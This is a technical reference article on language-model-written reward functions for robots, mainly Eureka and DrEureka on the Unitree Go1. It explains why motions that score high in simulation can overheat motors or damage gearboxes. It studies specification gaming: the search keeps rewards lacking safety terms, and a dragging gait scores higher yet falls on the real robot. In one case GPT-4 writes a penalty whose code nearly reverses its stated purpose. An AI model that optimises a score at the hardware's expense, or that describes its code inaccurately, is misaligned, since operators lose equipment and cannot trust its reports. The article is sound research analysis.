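# Machine-written robot rewards and motions that damage hardware

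## Rewards, motors and simulators

In reinforcement learning, a control program moves a robot, a piece of code called the reward function scores each moment of the motion, and a learning algorithm adjusts the control program to raise the total score. Engineers have long written reward functions by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have also had large language models write them from a description of the task and the simulator's source code. The best-documented case on real hardware is *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to write reward functions for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, and for a robot hand. The system trains a control program with each reward function that GPT-4 proposes, then gives GPT-4 the results for another round.

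Some of these rewards produce motions that real hardware cannot withstand. A gait that reaches its target speed in simulation can overload the motors, shake the legs or scrape a shin along the floor on the real robot.

### Learning to move in simulation

Time in reinforcement learning runs in steps, usually 50 a second for a walking robot. At each step a neural network, the policy, turns sensor readings into motor commands; the robot moves, and the reward function returns its number r. Training changes the network so as to raise the expected total

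G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, sits just below 1. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, who trained a walking policy for the Go1, set it to 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second ahead then counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds ahead for less than 1 per cent. Consequences that take minutes to arrive are, for the learning algorithm, as good as absent.

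Learning by trial and error takes many trials, and the robot falls in most of the early ones, so researchers run them in a physics simulator. In *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a running policy for the MIT Mini Cheetah, a 9 kg four-legged robot, on 400 million simulated time steps, or about 92 days of robot time. Training took under three hours because 4,000 simulated robots ran in parallel on one graphics card.

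The Go1 has twelve motors, three to a leg. In DrEureka its policy takes in the joint angles, the joint speeds, the direction of gravity and a short history of these readings and its own past outputs. It puts out twelve numbers, one for each joint, each setting a target angle rather than a torque (a turning force). The raw output is first multiplied by a scaling factor. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz multiply it by 0.2 and add it to the joint's angle in a normal standing pose, while *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2023) uses a factor of 0.25 on the Mini Cheetah.

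### From a target angle to a torque

A simple formula, the proportional-derivative or PD controller, turns the target angle into torque:

torque = Kp × (target − position) − Kd × velocity

The first term works like a spring with stiffness Kp that pulls the joint towards its target. The second works like a damper that resists motion. Ma and colleagues used Kp = 20 newton-metres per radian and Kd = 0.5 newton-metres per radian per second on the Go1. Margolis and colleagues had picked the same low values for the Mini Cheetah to encourage smooth motion, without tuning them.

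Suppose a joint rests exactly at its target, so the torque is zero. At the next step the policy moves the target by 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The joint has had no time to move, so the torque jumps to 20 × 0.5 = 10 N·m. A Mini Cheetah motor delivers at most 17 N·m, so this one change would use more than half its range. The torque then falls as the leg swings towards the target. When the joint has covered half the distance and is turning at 6 radians a second, the formula gives 20 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 N·m. A higher Kp makes the initial jump larger. With the Kp of 50 in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2023), the same 0.5 radians would require 25 N·m.

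If the target flips at every step between 0.25 radians above the joint's position and 0.25 below it, and the joint hardly moves in the 20 milliseconds between steps, the torque swings between +5 and −5 N·m 25 times a second. The average torque is zero and the leg trembles in place. The trembling might barely affect the measured running speed.

### How motions damage robots

Torque in an electric motor is proportional to current, and the heat produced in its windings is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. The trembling joint above averages zero torque, yet it heats its motor as much as a steady 5 N·m would. Brief torque spikes also produce more heat than their average torque suggests. A motor that gives 10 N·m for a tenth of the time and rests for the remainder averages 1 N·m, but it produces ten times as much heat as a motor that gives a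 steady 1 N·m.

Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, fitted this relation to measurements on the Unitree Go2, a newer relative of the Go1. Their heat term for one motor is

heat = k × τ² × (1 + α (T − 25 °C))

where τ is the torque, T the motor's temperature, and k and α are constants that they measured. The bracket is there because the resistance of the windings rises as they warm, so a hot motor wastes more power for the same torque. The Go2 shuts down when any one motor passes about 86 °C. With a 5 kg load in a 22 °C room, a learned walking policy reached that point after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. Another policy, which they trained to keep its motors cool, carried the same load for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out. The limit on the first robot was therefore a few hot joints. Heat also gathers in particular places on other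 machines: in outdoor runs with a wheeled variant of the Go2, *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links overheating to a hip torque that tended to climb during the run. A shutdown is the mild outcome. Sustained overheating may damage the hardware, as *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) points out.

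Torque reversals can damage a gearbox because there is always a little play between gear teeth, and when the torque reverses, the teeth cross the gap and strike the opposite face. A policy that reverses torque many times a second causes an impact each time. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their years of experiments at Google, warn that jerky motions may damage the gearbox and the actuators (the motor units that drive the joints), and that repeated falls quickly damage the robot. Much of their concern is with the random motions a robot makes while still learning on real hardware, a stage that training in simulation avoids. But they add that a finished gait may also be jerky or use enough energy to harm the robot.

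Impacts also load the gears, because the shock of a foot slamming down travels up the leg. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz penalize foot force partly to lower the risk of hardware damage. A joint can also hit a mechanical stop at the end of its range.

Wear also changes the robot that the policy has to control. Ibarz and colleagues report that in extreme cases a walking policy stopped working after a few weeks because the robot's dynamics had shifted. In their grasping work, finger wear reduced one policy's performance by 5 per cent within as few as 800 grasps.

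Many robots have a final safeguard against hardware damage. The Go1's controller, for example, cuts motor power when the load is too high, which is called a power-protection fault. Ma and colleagues encountered policies so jerky that they often triggered this fault immediately. The cut-off protects the motors, but a robot that loses power mid-stride can still fall.

### Hardware penalties

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot does something that wears it out. In the formulas below, w is a weight that the reward's author chooses, and the sums run over the joints.

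The torque penalty, −w × Σ τ², follows the heat in the windings directly. It has a natural rival in mechanical work, torque times joint speed. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), an early success in teaching a small quadruped called Minitaur to run, used a reward of only two terms, the distance covered in each step minus

w × Δt × |τ · q̇|

where Δt is the length of the step, q̇ is the vector of motor speeds, and w was 0.008. Work and heat part company when a joint carries a load without moving. A robot that stands in a deep crouch does no mechanical work, so this penalty is zero, while its knee motors warm steadily. The human-written reward for DrEureka's hand task, turning a cube in the fingers, has both terms.

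Penalizing work has a practical advantage, though. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a single penalty on power was easier to tune than separate penalties on torque, velocity and acceleration, each with its own units. Raising its weight from 0 to 1 cut power from 17.7 to 13.7 watts, with a small increase in the error in following the commanded speed, from 7.9 to 9.2 per cent.

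The joint-acceleration penalty, −w × Σ q̈², charges for sudden changes in how fast the joints turn. The action-rate penalty charges for sudden changes in the command:

−w × Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)²

where aₜ is the policy's output at step t. The two overlap without being the same. A leg pinned under the robot's weight may follow a trembling command only faintly, so its acceleration stays small while the torque swings. The action rate catches that case. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* adds a second-order version, Σ (aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)², applied to the target angles. A target that moves at constant speed costs nothing under it, whereas the first-order term charges for any movement of the target at all.

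The joint-limit penalty measures how far each joint has strayed past its allowed range:

−w × Σ [max(0, q_low − q) + max(0, q − q_high)]

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz penalize each joint beyond its limits with a weight of 100, compared with a weight of 5 for following the commanded speed. They made the penalty that large because their earlier policies had touched the limits for single time steps.

Too heavy a torque penalty can keep a robot from learning to walk on some terrains. Ségas and colleagues raised the squared-torque penalty of their ordinary walking policy to 0.0003, the largest weight at which the robot still learned to walk on all their terrains.

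### A reward that people wrote

For running, Ma and colleagues used a human-made reward from the Mini Cheetah work of Margolis and colleagues as their comparison. This reward is the sum of twelve terms at every time step.

| Term | Weight and formula | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | +0.02 × exp(−(speed error)² / 0.25) | Standing still, or running at the wrong speed |
| Turning speed | +0.01 × exp(−(turning error)² / 0.25) | Veering off course |
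| Vertical speed | −0.04 × (vertical speed)² | Bouncing |
| Roll and pitch speed | −0.001 × (rocking speed)² | Rocking of the body |
| Body height | −0.6 × (height error)² | Sinking into a crouch |
| Body tilt | −0.1 × (tilt)² | Leaning into the run |
| Collision | −0.02 during a collision | Legs striking each other or the body |
| Joint limits | −0.2 × radians past the limit | Joints running into their stops |
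| Torque | −0.000002 × Σ τ² | Hot, overloaded motors |
| Joint acceleration | −0.000000005 × Σ q̈² | Jerky legs |
| Action rate | −0.0002 × Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² | Trembling commands |
| Foot air time | +0.02 × seconds in the air, paid on landing | Shuffling and dragging the feet |

Margolis and colleagues took most of these terms from earlier work. They included the height and tilt penalties because their robot tended to sink its body and lean forward at high speed.

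Penalties on torque and acceleration can be significant despite their tiny weights, because torques and accelerations are large numbers. Perfect speed adds 0.02 to the reward per step. One motor at 10 N·m subtracts 0.0002, or 1 per cent of that, and all twelve at 10 N·m subtract 0.0024, or 12 per cent. With a scaling factor of 0.25, a jump of 0.5 radians in one joint's target corresponds to a change of 2 in the policy's output and subtracts 0.0008. A collision cancels the whole speed reward for that step, and so does a joint 0.1 radians past its limit.

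The motor penalties matter most once the robot reaches the right speed. The speed reward has a maximum, so among gaits that all run at that speed, the one with the lowest motor penalties scores highest, and training drifts towards it. A robot that is 0.5 m/s too slow loses about 0.0126 per step, roughly five times the penalty for running all twelve motors at 10 N·m, so a policy gains if it can make up the speed with high torque. The person or language model that writes the reward sets this trade-off by choosing the weights.

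### Domain randomization and sim-to-real transfer

Domain randomization means varying the simulator's physical values during training, so that the policy cannot rely on any one setting. Margolis and colleagues varied ground friction from 0.05 to 4, the payload from −1 to 3 kg, the body's centre of mass by 10 cm either way, and motor strength from 90 to 110 per cent of its nominal value. The ranges are meant to include the real robot's values. Wide ranges tend to make the policy cautious, because a single behaviour must work on both ice and grass. In DrEureka, the language model chooses these ranges and writes the reward.

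Sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy trained in simulation and running it on a real robot, often without further training. Performance usually drops. When Margolis and colleagues commanded a speed of 6 m/s, their policies reached 5.46 m/s in simulation and 3.81 m/s on the real Mini Cheetah. Those policies had a module that estimates properties such as friction and load from the last 15 sensor readings. Policies trained with domain randomization alone fell from 5.07 m/s to 2.49 m/s. Both tests were run near the robot's physical limits, where the gap is clearest. The loss is often smaller at walking speeds.

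### Why a simulated motor costs nothing to overdrive

A basic simulator models a motor with only the PD formula, which gives a torque that the physics engine applies to a rigid leg. It leaves out heating in the windings and wear on the gear teeth.

Engineers can add some of the missing physics to the simulator. *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* builds in the motor's operating limits, so that torque saturates as it would on the robot. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz recorded joint data from a moving Go1 and trained a small network to predict the torque its motors deliver. Before they added this network, their policies had serious trouble on the real robot. Both methods make the simulated torque more accurate, but neither adds a penalty for using it.

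Overheating is harder to penalize. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) first had to build a thermal model of the whole robot and integrate it into Isaac Gym, the simulator that DrEureka also uses. Motors also heat slowly compared with a training episode, which lasts seconds. Ségas and colleagues estimate that an extra 10 watts of heat in a motor raises its temperature by about half a degree over 20 seconds, but raises the temperature it would eventually settle at by roughly twenty degrees. They therefore penalize the predicted final temperature, which they compute from about one second of torques and joint speeds. The ordinary policy that overheated in 19 minutes was trained with penalties on joint power and on uneven power across the joints, so motor-related terms in a reward do not guarantee a cool motor.

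Falls also have little consequence in simulation. The Minitaur's training episodes ended when its body tilted by more than 0.5 radians, and the next episode began with an intact robot. The policy lost only the reward it would have collected by staying up.

The only penalty for rough treatment in simulation is thus whatever the reward function subtracts for it. Without a torque or smoothness term, there is no penalty, and Ma and colleagues observe that a robot can often score higher in simulation by over-exerting its motors.

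## Why a high simulator score can come from a damaging motion

Engineers who write a reward by hand usually train a policy, watch what the robot does, and revise the reward. A language model that writes rewards usually gets numbers from the simulator instead of seeing the motion. One of these numbers, the task score (written F in the papers), determines which rewards are kept. It measures success at the task, such as how close the robot came to a target speed, and usually includes nothing about the motors.

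### How Eureka searches for a reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the search method that DrEureka later applied to real robots. In a survey cited in the paper, 92 per cent of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent said their rewards were sub-optimal. Eureka uses GPT-4 to do the trial and error, in five steps.

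1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. The code lists the available quantities (torso height, joint speeds, the last command), and a reward may use only those.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in separate attempts. Some of them crash. If half did, the chance that all 16 would crash is about 1 in 65,000, and on every task the first batch held at least one that ran.
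3. A standard learning algorithm trains one policy on each working reward, in a single run.
4. The task score ranks the policies. The search keeps the reward behind the best one and drops the others.
5. GPT-4 receives the winning code with a log of its training, and writes 16 new rewards that start from it.

The search runs for five rounds and produces 80 rewards. Ma and colleagues ran five such searches for each task, which took up to 400 training runs per task, and reported the best of the five.

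Ma and colleagues call the log in the last step "reward reflection". It lists the value of each reward component and the task score at about ten points in training, so GPT-4 can work out which part of its formula had an effect. When they gave GPT-4 only the task score, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

Along with the log, the prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or discarding any reward component that barely changes during training. A joint-limit penalty stays at zero throughout training if the robot keeps clear of its limits, so this test can't distinguish a penalty that is working from a useless one. In one humanoid search, GPT-4 deleted a tracking term because all its values were zero. It could delete a hardware penalty for the same reason.

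### What the task score leaves out

In symbols, the search looks for the reward R that gives the highest

F(A(R))

where A(R) is the policy that training produces from R. A torque penalty sits inside R. It can change F only indirectly, by changing how well the trained robot does the task.

Each of Eureka's tasks came with its own score, F. For a humanoid and a four-legged "ant", F is the distance gained at each step. For the quadruped ANYmal, it is the negative of the error in following a commanded speed. For a robot arm, it is whether a cabinet door is open far enough, and for two robot hands, it is how many times in a row they turned an object to a target orientation. Nearly all of the 20 two-handed tasks have a yes-or-no score. None of these formulas includes torque, energy, joint acceleration or action rate.

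Suppose two of the 16 rewards in a batch are identical except that one has a torque penalty. If the penalty makes the robot slightly slower, the other reward wins the round, and GPT-4 builds the next 16 on code that has no torque term. If the penalty leaves the speed unchanged, chance in a single training run decides which of the two ranks higher. The penalty gives a reward a reliable advantage only when it also helps the robot do the task. In DrEureka, Ma and colleagues also concluded that the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

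A penalty can still get in, and sometimes it does help. One of the logs that Ma and colleagues printed comes from the humanoid task. The winner of the second round added two terms,

exp(speed) + exp(torso height)

and had no motor term at all. Each extra metre per second multiplies the first term by 2.7. By the end of training it averaged about 204 against 3.3 for the second, so almost any amount of effort was worth a little more speed. (The speed terms in the previous section's human-written reward level off at the target, which is much safer.) This reward scored 3.79. In the next round GPT-4 flattened the speed term and, without a request for it, added a penalty on the size of the policy's commands, to save energy. The new reward scored 4.37. GPT-4 had changed several things at once, so the penalty may or may not deserve the credit.

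The name of a penalty does not guarantee its effect, either. In a search for a robot hand that turns an object, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. For an object that spins at ω, above a threshold of 5, the code subtracts

exp(−10 × (ω − 5))

and below the threshold it subtracts nothing. Just above 5 the penalty is close to 1, about three times what the hand was earning for getting the orientation right. At 6 it is 0.00005. A fast spin is therefore practically free, and only a narrow band of speeds costs anything, which is nearly the reverse of the description. The task score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 all the same. Nothing in the loop compares the description of a term with its behaviour, so an error like this one survives as long as the score goes up.

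### Eureka's results

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, all in the Isaac Gym simulator. Its rewards beat the ones that human experts had written on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. The average rests on a normalized score,

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

in which "sparse" is the result of training directly on the task score, with no shaping. A value of 1 means parity with the human reward. Eureka beat some human rewards by so much that Ma and colleagues limited each task's value to between 0 and 3 before averaging. One cabinet-opening reward had reached almost 12.

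The Eureka researchers also trained a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen for many cycles in a row, which they describe as a first. In a second simulator, MuJoCo, a humanoid trained on a Eureka reward reached a forward speed of 7.68, against 5.92 with the official human-written reward. If anything, the comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage, because engineers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the human rewards.

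Ma and colleagues asked whether a language model can write rewards from which a simulated robot learns well. Their 2023 results were strong evidence that it can, though newer models have long since replaced the one they used. They used no physical robot and compared the model's rewards with human-written ones by task score, so the comparison could not have detected a gait that scored well by running the motors too hard. They did recognise that the task score may not match what people want, and they tried a variant in which a person's comments replaced the automatic log.

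### A dragging gait on the Go1

The clearest hardware test of a search like this is an ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a system) in DrEureka. DrEureka adds a safety instruction to the prompt, a few sentences that ask for steady and smooth motion. Ma and colleagues removed it, leaving GPT-4 with only the environment code and a request to make the Go1 run forward at exactly 2.0 m/s. They trained both policies in the comparison without domain randomization, so any difference comes from the rewards.

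| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real Go1 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Without safety instruction | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

In the simulator, the robot trained without the instruction ran with three of its feet and its hip dragging on the ground. On the real Go1, the same policy made the robot fall on its face at the starting line.

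For the running task, the task score F adds up exp(−(speed error)² / 0.25) over the steps of an episode. A robot that holds 1.83 m/s collects about 0.89 per step, and one that holds 1.70 m/s collects about 0.70. The two rewards came from separate searches, but if they had been in the same batch of 16, the dragging gait would have scored more than a quarter higher, and the next round would have started from its reward.

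The failing reward was not simply careless about smoothness. It had three terms:

exp(−(v − 2)² / 2) − 0.25 × |aₜ − aₜ₋₁| − 0.25 × ‖ω‖

Here v is the forward speed, aₜ the policy's output at step t, and ω the rotation speed of the body about all three axes. The second term is an action-rate penalty and the third discourages rocking and turning. (The paper's discussion of this test refers readers to the formula of the human-written reward by mistake. That one does have a torque penalty.)

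Neither penalty in the failing reward was especially weak. When one joint's command jumps by 2, the human-written reward in the previous section subtracts 4 per cent of its forward-speed reward. The failing reward subtracts about the same share if its vertical bars mean an average over the twelve joints, as they do in DrEureka's reward for balancing on a ball. If they mean the length of the vector, it subtracts half of the speed reward. When the body rocks at 1 radian a second, the human-written reward subtracts 5 per cent of the speed reward and the failing one subtracts 25 per cent.

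The failing reward has no terms for body height, body tilt, joint limits, collisions, torque or lifting the feet. Under the human-written reward, a body that sinks 15 cm below its target height loses two-thirds of the forward-speed reward at every step, so dragging a hip would earn little reward. The failing reward has no such penalty. Its rocking penalty may even have encouraged the drag, since a body that rests partly on the floor has less room to rock, though Ma and colleagues did not test that. Their explanation is that a generic smoothing term does not rule out awkward behaviour.

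Checking the failing code for a smoothness penalty would not have exposed the problem, because the code had one. The penalty addressed trembling, but the search found a different failure that the reward did not cover.

Each prompt contributed only one final reward to the test. The spread in the table comes from repeated training and trials with that reward, so we can learn little from it about how often a new search without the instruction would produce a gait this bad. Such a search might also have found a good height term on its own. Ma and colleagues give no torque reading for the failing policy, so the result is evidence of scraping and falling, but it is unknown whether the motors were also overloaded.

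### Two tasks for a robot arm

For arms and grippers the evidence is thinner. A student course project at Stanford looked at the question directly, in simulation, and it deserves the weight of a course project and no more. The students had GPT-4o write rewards for two tasks with a Fetch robot arm, picking up an object and placing it, and sliding an object to a target. They compared a reward from a single attempt with one that GPT-4o had refined over several rounds, in the manner of Eureka. They then tried three mitigations:

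- keeping the policy close to a reference policy that they had trained on plain success or failure
- generating three rewards and using whichever gave the lowest value at each moment
- subtracting penalties for large commands, abrupt changes and task-specific hazards such as dropping the object

Besides success, they counted how often the command exceeded a set size and how often it changed by more than a set amount from one step to the next. They called the second measure jerk, which is close to what this reference calls action rate. All figures in the table are percentages.

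| Reward or mitigation | Pick and place: success | Large commands | Jerk | Slide: success | Large commands | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 37 | 34.1 | 31.8 | 14 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Refined over rounds | 52 | 15.5 | 24.4 | 64 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Close to reference policy | 93 | 23.3 | 57.5 | 58 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| Lowest of three rewards | 4 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 52 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Motion penalties | 3 | 59.2 | 0.1 | 62 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

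Besides improving success, refinement cut large commands on both tasks and jerk on one of them. But on the sliding task, jerk rose from 8.8 to 14.3 per cent while success rose from 14 to 64 per cent.

On the sliding task, the policy trained with the refined reward succeeded 64 per cent of the time. The policy trained with motion penalties succeeded 62 per cent of the time, with a third as much jerk and a quarter as many large commands. A search that ranks by success alone would keep the rougher policy because of a two-point difference, which is well within chance over 100 test episodes. On pick and place, the policy with by far the highest success was also by far the jerkiest.

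The penalties reduced success on pick and place to 3 per cent, and the arm still exceeded the size limit in 59 per cent of steps. Its command hardly changed, so it was presumably pushing hard and steadily in one direction. The students also varied the penalty weight. On the sliding task, a weight ten times smaller gave 47 per cent success and one ten times larger gave none.

The experiments did not measure force, torque or collisions, and none ran on a real arm. A command above a threshold suggests a risk to the hardware but does not measure the load on it.

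### A sprinting humanoid

Hardware measurements would be especially welcome for humanoids, which have more joints to overload and further to fall. In *STRIDE*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied a loop much like Eureka's to a 16-joint humanoid of their own design. GPT-4o mini wrote ten rewards a round for three rounds, and the robot learned to sprint in the Isaac Gym simulator on flat, wavy and randomly uneven ground.

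The STRIDE paper reports that STRIDE scored three times as high as Eureka on wavy ground and about two and a half times as high on uneven ground. It also prints frames of the two gaits at 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds, and describes the STRIDE robot as running more fluidly, with better joint coordination and posture. The score is the highest task completion rate across five training runs, so four poor runs would not lower it.

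Wu and colleagues did not measure torque or use a physical robot. In their prompt, they ask for penalties on "unnecessary energy consumption" and suggest an energy term in the reward, and they list energy efficiency among the criteria the loop uses to judge a policy. But they report no energy figures, so a reader cannot tell whether the energy term had any effect, or whether GPT-4o mini gave it a weight large enough to matter.

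The comparison with Eureka is also hard to interpret because of STRIDE's prompt. Wu and colleagues describe STRIDE as free of task-specific prompts, but their printed prompt includes an instruction to run like the sprinter Usain Bolt. It sets the knee's bend during the swing at 90 to 120 degrees, the torso's forward lean at 20 to 25 degrees and the step length at 2.5 to 3 metres, and it forbids knock knees. These instructions could easily account for a better-looking gait. They do not protect the motors, and steps that long would probably require very high torque at the robot's hip and knee and cause hard landings.

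## The case for asking the language model to write safe rewards

The prompt that led to the dragging gait gave GPT-4 only one requirement, a target speed. DrEureka adds the missing requirements to the prompt, in plain English, before GPT-4 writes any code. Ma and colleagues argue that this is better than letting the search find the reward that produces the fastest gait and then having an engineer add hardware penalties to it.

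### The trouble with adding penalties later

In 2023 Ma and colleagues thought Eureka's strong simulation results boded well for real robots. An appendix to their paper describes a preliminary test in which a real robot hopped under a policy trained on a Eureka reward. They are more sceptical in DrEureka, where they argue that Eureka's search drifts towards rewards without safety terms because it treats the simulator as if it were the place where the robot will work.

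Ma and colleagues see two problems with adding a torque or smoothness penalty to the finished reward. An engineer has to define each penalty by hand, which is the work the system is meant to save. The engineer also sets the penalty's weight without considering how it interacts with the other terms, and if the penalty outweighs them, the robot may become so cautious that it hardly does the task.

For example, suppose the reward for running at 2 m/s is exp(−(v − 2)² / 2), where v is the forward speed, and an engineer subtracts 0.5 for each unit of change in the policy's command. A robot that stands still gets exp(−2), about 0.14, with no penalty. A robot whose command changes by 1.5 at every step loses 0.75, so it must get about 0.89 from the speed term to do better than standing still. That requires running faster than 1.5 m/s. Any slower gait with the same command changes scores lower than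 standing still, so training can easily stall. Ségas and colleagues ran into a similar limit with their torque penalty on the Go2.

According to *ECO* (2026), a paper on energy use in humanoid walking, energy penalties are often too weak to do much about excessive joint torque, because engineers avoid disturbing the main task. The penalty weights are also hard to tune because they have no clear physical meaning.

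Ma and colleagues have GPT-4 write the safety terms together with the task terms. They hypothesize that a language model told about safety can "naturally balance the weighting" of all the components and account for interactions between them that a plain sum cannot express. This hypothesis depends on how well GPT-4 chooses numerical values, and it is the part of the argument most open to dispute.

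### The three stages of DrEureka

To write the reward, DrEureka runs Eureka's search with the same settings but a longer prompt, which includes the safety instruction in every round. The search returns the best reward and the policy trained on it.

**Testing the policy under changed physics.** DrEureka then measures how much the simulator's physics can change before this policy fails. It varies one physical value at a time, such as friction, across settings of very different sizes while everything else stays at its default. The lowest and highest settings at which the policy still meets a success criterion become the range for that value. Ma and colleagues call the list of ranges a reward-aware physics prior. The test is quick because it needs no new training and many simulations can run at once. The ranges are tied to a particular policy because some physics may be impossible to learn with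 a given reward. Simulating ground too slippery for any policy to run on, for example, wastes training time.

GPT-4 receives the list of ranges and chooses which values to randomize and how widely. The prompt includes a warning that more randomization makes the task harder to learn. GPT-4 gives 16 independent answers, and DrEureka trains new policies on each, all with the same reward.

The table follows some of these values through the process for the running task. The last column comes from one of GPT-4's 16 answers.

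| Physical value | Settings tried | Range that passed | GPT-4's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Bounciness of contacts | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (multiple of normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Speed of random pushes (m/s) | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

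GPT-4 narrowed the ranges and justified the changes as an engineer might. For example, it cut the range for bounciness because a running robot has little use for bouncing. It also raised the lowest friction to 0.5, although the policy had passed the test at zero.

The test changes one value at a time, so it cannot show whether the policy would work with weak motors and a heavy load together. Its success criterion also measures only task performance, so a policy that held its speed under an extra 5 kg by using far more torque would pass.

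Ma and colleagues do not rank the final policies in simulation, because each one trained under its own physics and the scores are not comparable. They ran policies from all 16 configurations on the real robot and reported both the average and the best. They list the lack of a method for choosing among the policies as a limitation. It is a significant one for hardware, because finding the good policies requires running the bad ones on the robot too.

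### The running prompt and GPT-4's reward

The prompt for the Go1 starts with the request used in the ablation, to run forward at exactly 2.0 m/s. It adds that the trained policy has to work on a real robot, and that the motion should be "as steady and stable as possible" with a minimal action rate. It also specifies that the torso should stay level near a height of 0.34 metres, and that the legs should move smoothly and avoid their joint limits.

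GPT-4's final reward is a product of five factors:

r = exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5 |z − 0.34|) × exp(−5 ‖g − g₀‖) × L × exp(−0.1 ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖)

Here z is the height of the torso. The vector g is the direction of gravity measured from the robot's body, and g₀ is its value when the body is level. L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. The last factor depends on the magnitude of the change in the twelve-number command from one step to the next. Each factor is 1 when the robot does exactly what the prompt describes.

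| Factor | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 m/s too slow | 0.61 |
| Height | Torso 0.1 m too low | exp(−0.5) = 0.61 |
| Orientation | Body tilted by 10 degrees | 0.42 |
| Joint limits | One joint past its limit | 0 |
| Smoothness | Command change of length 1 | exp(−0.1) = 0.90 |

A robot that runs at exactly 2 m/s with its torso 0.1 m low and tilted by 10 degrees gets a reward of at most 0.61 × 0.42, or about 0.25. Running faster can't make up the loss, because the speed factor is already at its maximum. If the terms were added instead, bad posture would lower the reward by a fixed amount, which gains on other terms may outweigh.

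The product also discourages movement less early in training. In the calculation above, an additive penalty made every gait slower than 1.5 m/s worse than standing still. Under GPT-4's reward, a robot whose command changes by 1.5 per step keeps 86 per cent of what it would otherwise earn, so moving earns more than standing still from about 0.15 m/s upwards. The small coefficient of 0.1 explains part of the difference, but even with a coefficient of 0.5 the threshold would be 0.75 m/s. The product also never drops below zero, so the robot gains nothing by falling over early to escape its penalties, as it might under a sum that goes negative. The prompt did not mention multiplying the terms, so the reward is some evidence that GPT-4 can handle interactions between them.

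The joint-limit factor is cruder because it removes the robot's whole reward for a step whether a joint is a thousandth of a radian past its limit or half a radian past it. Training therefore gets no signal that the smaller violation is better.

The smoothness factor doesn't clearly explain the better gait, because the reward that failed on the real Go1 may have penalized changes in action more heavily than the successful one did. The failing reward subtracted 0.25 per unit of action change from a speed reward of at most 1, and that penalty can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, a change of length 1 lowered the reward by 0.25, more than twice the 0.10 in the successful reward. On the looser reading, it lowered the reward by 0.02 to 0.07.

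The two rewards differ much more in their posture terms, because the failing reward had none. Suppose two robots run at 1.83 m/s, both with a command change of length 1 per step. One is nearly upright, with its torso 2 cm low and a tilt of 3 degrees. The other drags a hip, with its torso 15 cm low and a tilt of 10 degrees. GPT-4's reward gives the first about 0.53 per step and the second about 0.15. The failing reward scores them the same, apart from its penalty for body rotation. These postures are invented for illustration, but the gap suggests that the height and orientation factors were mainly responsible for excluding the dragging gait. This is an inference from the formulas, because the published ablation removes the whole safety instruction at once and doesn't test each factor separately.

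Every factor in the reward corresponds to a phrase in the prompt. GPT-4 supplied the formulas, the coefficients and the idea of multiplying the factors together. A person decided which aspects of the motion mattered and gave the torso height to the centimetre. The manual work that Ma and colleagues object to is therefore much lighter, because a person writes a few sentences instead of tuning code, but some of it remains.

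Unlike the human-written reward, DrEureka's reward has no term for torque or joint acceleration, and the prompt does not mention them. It can reduce motor load only indirectly, by rewarding smoother commands and an upright body.

### Results on the real Go1

For every configuration, Ma and colleagues trained three policies from different random seeds, ran them along a 5-metre track in their laboratory, and measured forward speed and distance covered. The figures are averages with standard deviations across trials and seeds.

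| Configuration | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and randomization | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |
| Plain Eureka | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 configurations | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| DrEureka, best configuration | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |

Plain Eureka is the dragging policy from the ablation, with neither the safety instruction nor domain randomization.

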